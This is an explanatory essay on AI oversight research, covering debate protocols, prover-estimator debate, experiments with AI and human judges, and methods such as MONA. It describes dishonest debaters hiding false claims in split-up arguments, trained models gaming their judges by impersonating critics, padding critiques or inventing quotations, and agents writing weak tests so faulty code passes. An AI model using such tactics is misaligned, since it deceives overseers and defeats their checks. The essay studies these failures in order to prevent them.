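When an answer is too hard for people to judge alone, a developer can have an AI point out mistakes in the answer. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which AI critiques helped people find problems in summaries and bugs in code.

The main example is a contract that runs to thousands of pages and would be too expensive to check in full. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, can point to a few faulty lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

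But the critique may be wrong. A definition on page 900 might close an apparent loophole on page 40, and the person needs to know that too. Debate, which the Sparrow researchers had suggested for hard cases, therefore lets both sides criticise. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. In their proposal, two copies of one AI argue and a judge decides which has won.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The AI that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a software library, and the coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library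 from the one documented. A person can then check the version without reading the rest of the code.

This can save the judge a huge amount of work. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones and the debate goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks only one. In the theory of computation, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which researchers believe contains problems far harder than the judge could solve or check alone.

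That result assumes ideal debaters. In practice, debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, and Shah and colleagues call this a major focus of current work. A dishonest debater might, for instance, assert something in one line of argument that it would deny in another, since the judge will see only one of them. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent may question the debater after the debater's memory of the debate has been erased, and any contradiction counts against the debater.

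The main alternative they discuss is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers accept that the feedback is flawed and try to train a strong model to learn what its weaker supervisors intended rather than their mistakes. Shah and colleagues prefer debate because its theory makes them more hopeful about improving the feedback than about understanding and controlling how a model generalises. This is a judgement about which research is more likely to succeed, and they don't report an experiment comparing the two.

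### When neither side can find the lie

The theory has a serious gap, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false.

Suppose an AI claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false but doesn't reveal the factors, which may be impractical to find. The AI divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that each one is empty. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which to challenge. The AI then splits the chosen interval into ten again. After five rounds, the chance that the opponent has guessed right every time is 1 in 100,000.

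An earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which loses most of the saved effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, first posted in 2025, still splits up the argument but changes the opponent's role. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer, while the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, on average larger the more likely the estimator thinks its answer is.
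2. The prover splits the question into smaller claims. It also states whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these don't fit its earlier probability, the prover gains by having named the direction of the error correctly and loses by having named the wrong one.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the two repeat the process on that claim.
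5. Human judgement settles the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each interval a 90% chance of being empty. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will usually pick an empty interval, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits the claim again, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Rewards depend on the size of the error, so hiding the lie earns the prover almost nothing.

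Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can defend itself in this way using computing power comparable to the prover's. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so that number has to stay small.

When the prover is honest, the estimator could undermine a sound argument by casting slight doubt on every part. The proof that honesty is rewarded therefore assumes that the prover can answer all the smaller questions it raises, and that its argument is stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

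For the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did, ρ is 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study means at most a 20% chance that the claim is wrong. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

If a true answer has only unstable arguments in its favour, the protocol will reject it. A false answer still gains nothing from an unstable argument, so the method needs the assumption to be useful, but not to be safe. The guarantees also hold on average, not for every question. The original preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

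### Does debate help the judge?

The first large test at Google DeepMind gave mixed results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four AI judges. One judge was a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the others were the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. The researchers used nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images, and took 128 questions from each, all with two possible answers.

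Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI consultant argues for an answer and the judge can question the consultant. Consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether debate beats asking the judge the question directly.

Debate helped judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, except when the judge was Gemma 7B. But judges did best when they read the article themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1) and made the other two judges less accurate. On questions about images, it made no significant difference.

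Debate looked better when the AI could choose its own answer. A judge listening to one consultant was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When an opponent argued back, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. The researchers also read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the losing side had correctly identified the flaw.

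Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy for three pairs and had no effect for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

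People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, choosing questions so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The improvement is large, but there were only two options, so people still did only slightly better than chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most others had no comparable gain.

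### Training models to debate

In these experiments, researchers only prompted models to debate. The theory is about models trained to win, which might argue much better or learn to fool the judge. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of their team's effort on amplified oversight was going into debate experiments, which they had not yet published.

In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model both wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used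 them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on the correct answers. The critic made only a small difference to peak accuracy, but with it accuracy stayed near the peak. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers to compare with can't tell when to stop training.

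The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge further, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the writer reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

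The results are encouraging for mathematics, where an incorrect step is incorrect no matter who describes it. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the results will hold in subjects without checkable answers, where developers need debate most.

### Helping people check facts

AI can also help a judge in ways other than debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Their AI rater searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common label, and measured the rater's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that label.

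The AI was more accurate than people overall, but not when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for those sentences and the AI's label for the rest.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual human raters | 75.1% |
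| Majority vote of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI and human ratings combined by AI confidence | 89.3% |
| The same, with human raters shown evidence | 91.3% |

The unaided human figures come from 475 people. The researchers then gave separate groups, averaging 72 people, different parts of the AI's output to find out what kind of help worked best. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided individual raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence reached 73.3%, the only significant improvement.

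Adding the AI's explanation, label and confidence led people to rely on the AI too much. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to about 84%, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. In a single-turn debate, another group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. They did no better than unaided raters and may have ignored the arguments.

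Some of the final gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice. The raters who produced the higher figure worked later, and the researchers allowed people from earlier rounds to take part again. In a further round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference for them, and the AI's full output made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new raters may therefore need replacing within a few rounds.

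### Removing the incentive to cheat

Google DeepMind has also looked for training methods that are safe even when the overseer misses something. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the overseer rewards each step according to how useful it looks for the future, and training ignores the rewards that later steps bring. Suppose a programming agent writes weak tests so that its faulty code will pass them later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the weak tests because they led to a reward. Under MONA, the later success doesn't count towards the reward for writing the tests, so the agent has no incentive to set up the trick, even if the overseer could never have detected it. Shah and Farquhar explain that the agent can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can recognise and forecast their benefits. A plan that nobody understands in advance earns no reward,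 even if it is brilliant.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that help from AI doesn't remove the judge's own biases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions after talking to a GPT-4 model. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Showing participants arguments for both answers first made no overall difference, though it improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even false ones.

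Shah and colleagues suggest both correcting for biases and avoiding situations in which people are extremely biased. Carro and colleagues used several judges and gave some votes more weight than others, which raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This method can't correct a bias that all the judges share.

Another objection is that an AI may have good reasons that it can't put into words. It may have learned a pattern from millions of examples that can't be described concisely, as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. A debater could then lose while defending the right answer. Shah and colleagues accept that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account but don't explain how. Some researchers have tried to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. One prominent method, which uses no labelled examples, turned out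 to pick up whatever feature stood out most in the data, which wasn't necessarily the truth.

The hardest objection to answer is that today's experiments may not resemble people overseeing superhuman AI. Hiding an article from the judge creates a gap in knowledge, but a superhuman AI might also reason and persuade better than the judge. A weak AI judge may follow arguments too poorly to stand in for a person. Tasks are also hard to choose, because ordinary RLHF can handle easy ones and current models may be unable to debate very hard ones. Shah and colleagues acknowledge these problems and plan to combine theory, which doesn't depend on current models, with experiments on both human and AI judges.

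*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate did best for a given skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Kenton and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that the gap may be narrower in practice, because developers could use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, their experiment would be fairly realistic. People would still have to decide whether they can trust the model doing the judging.
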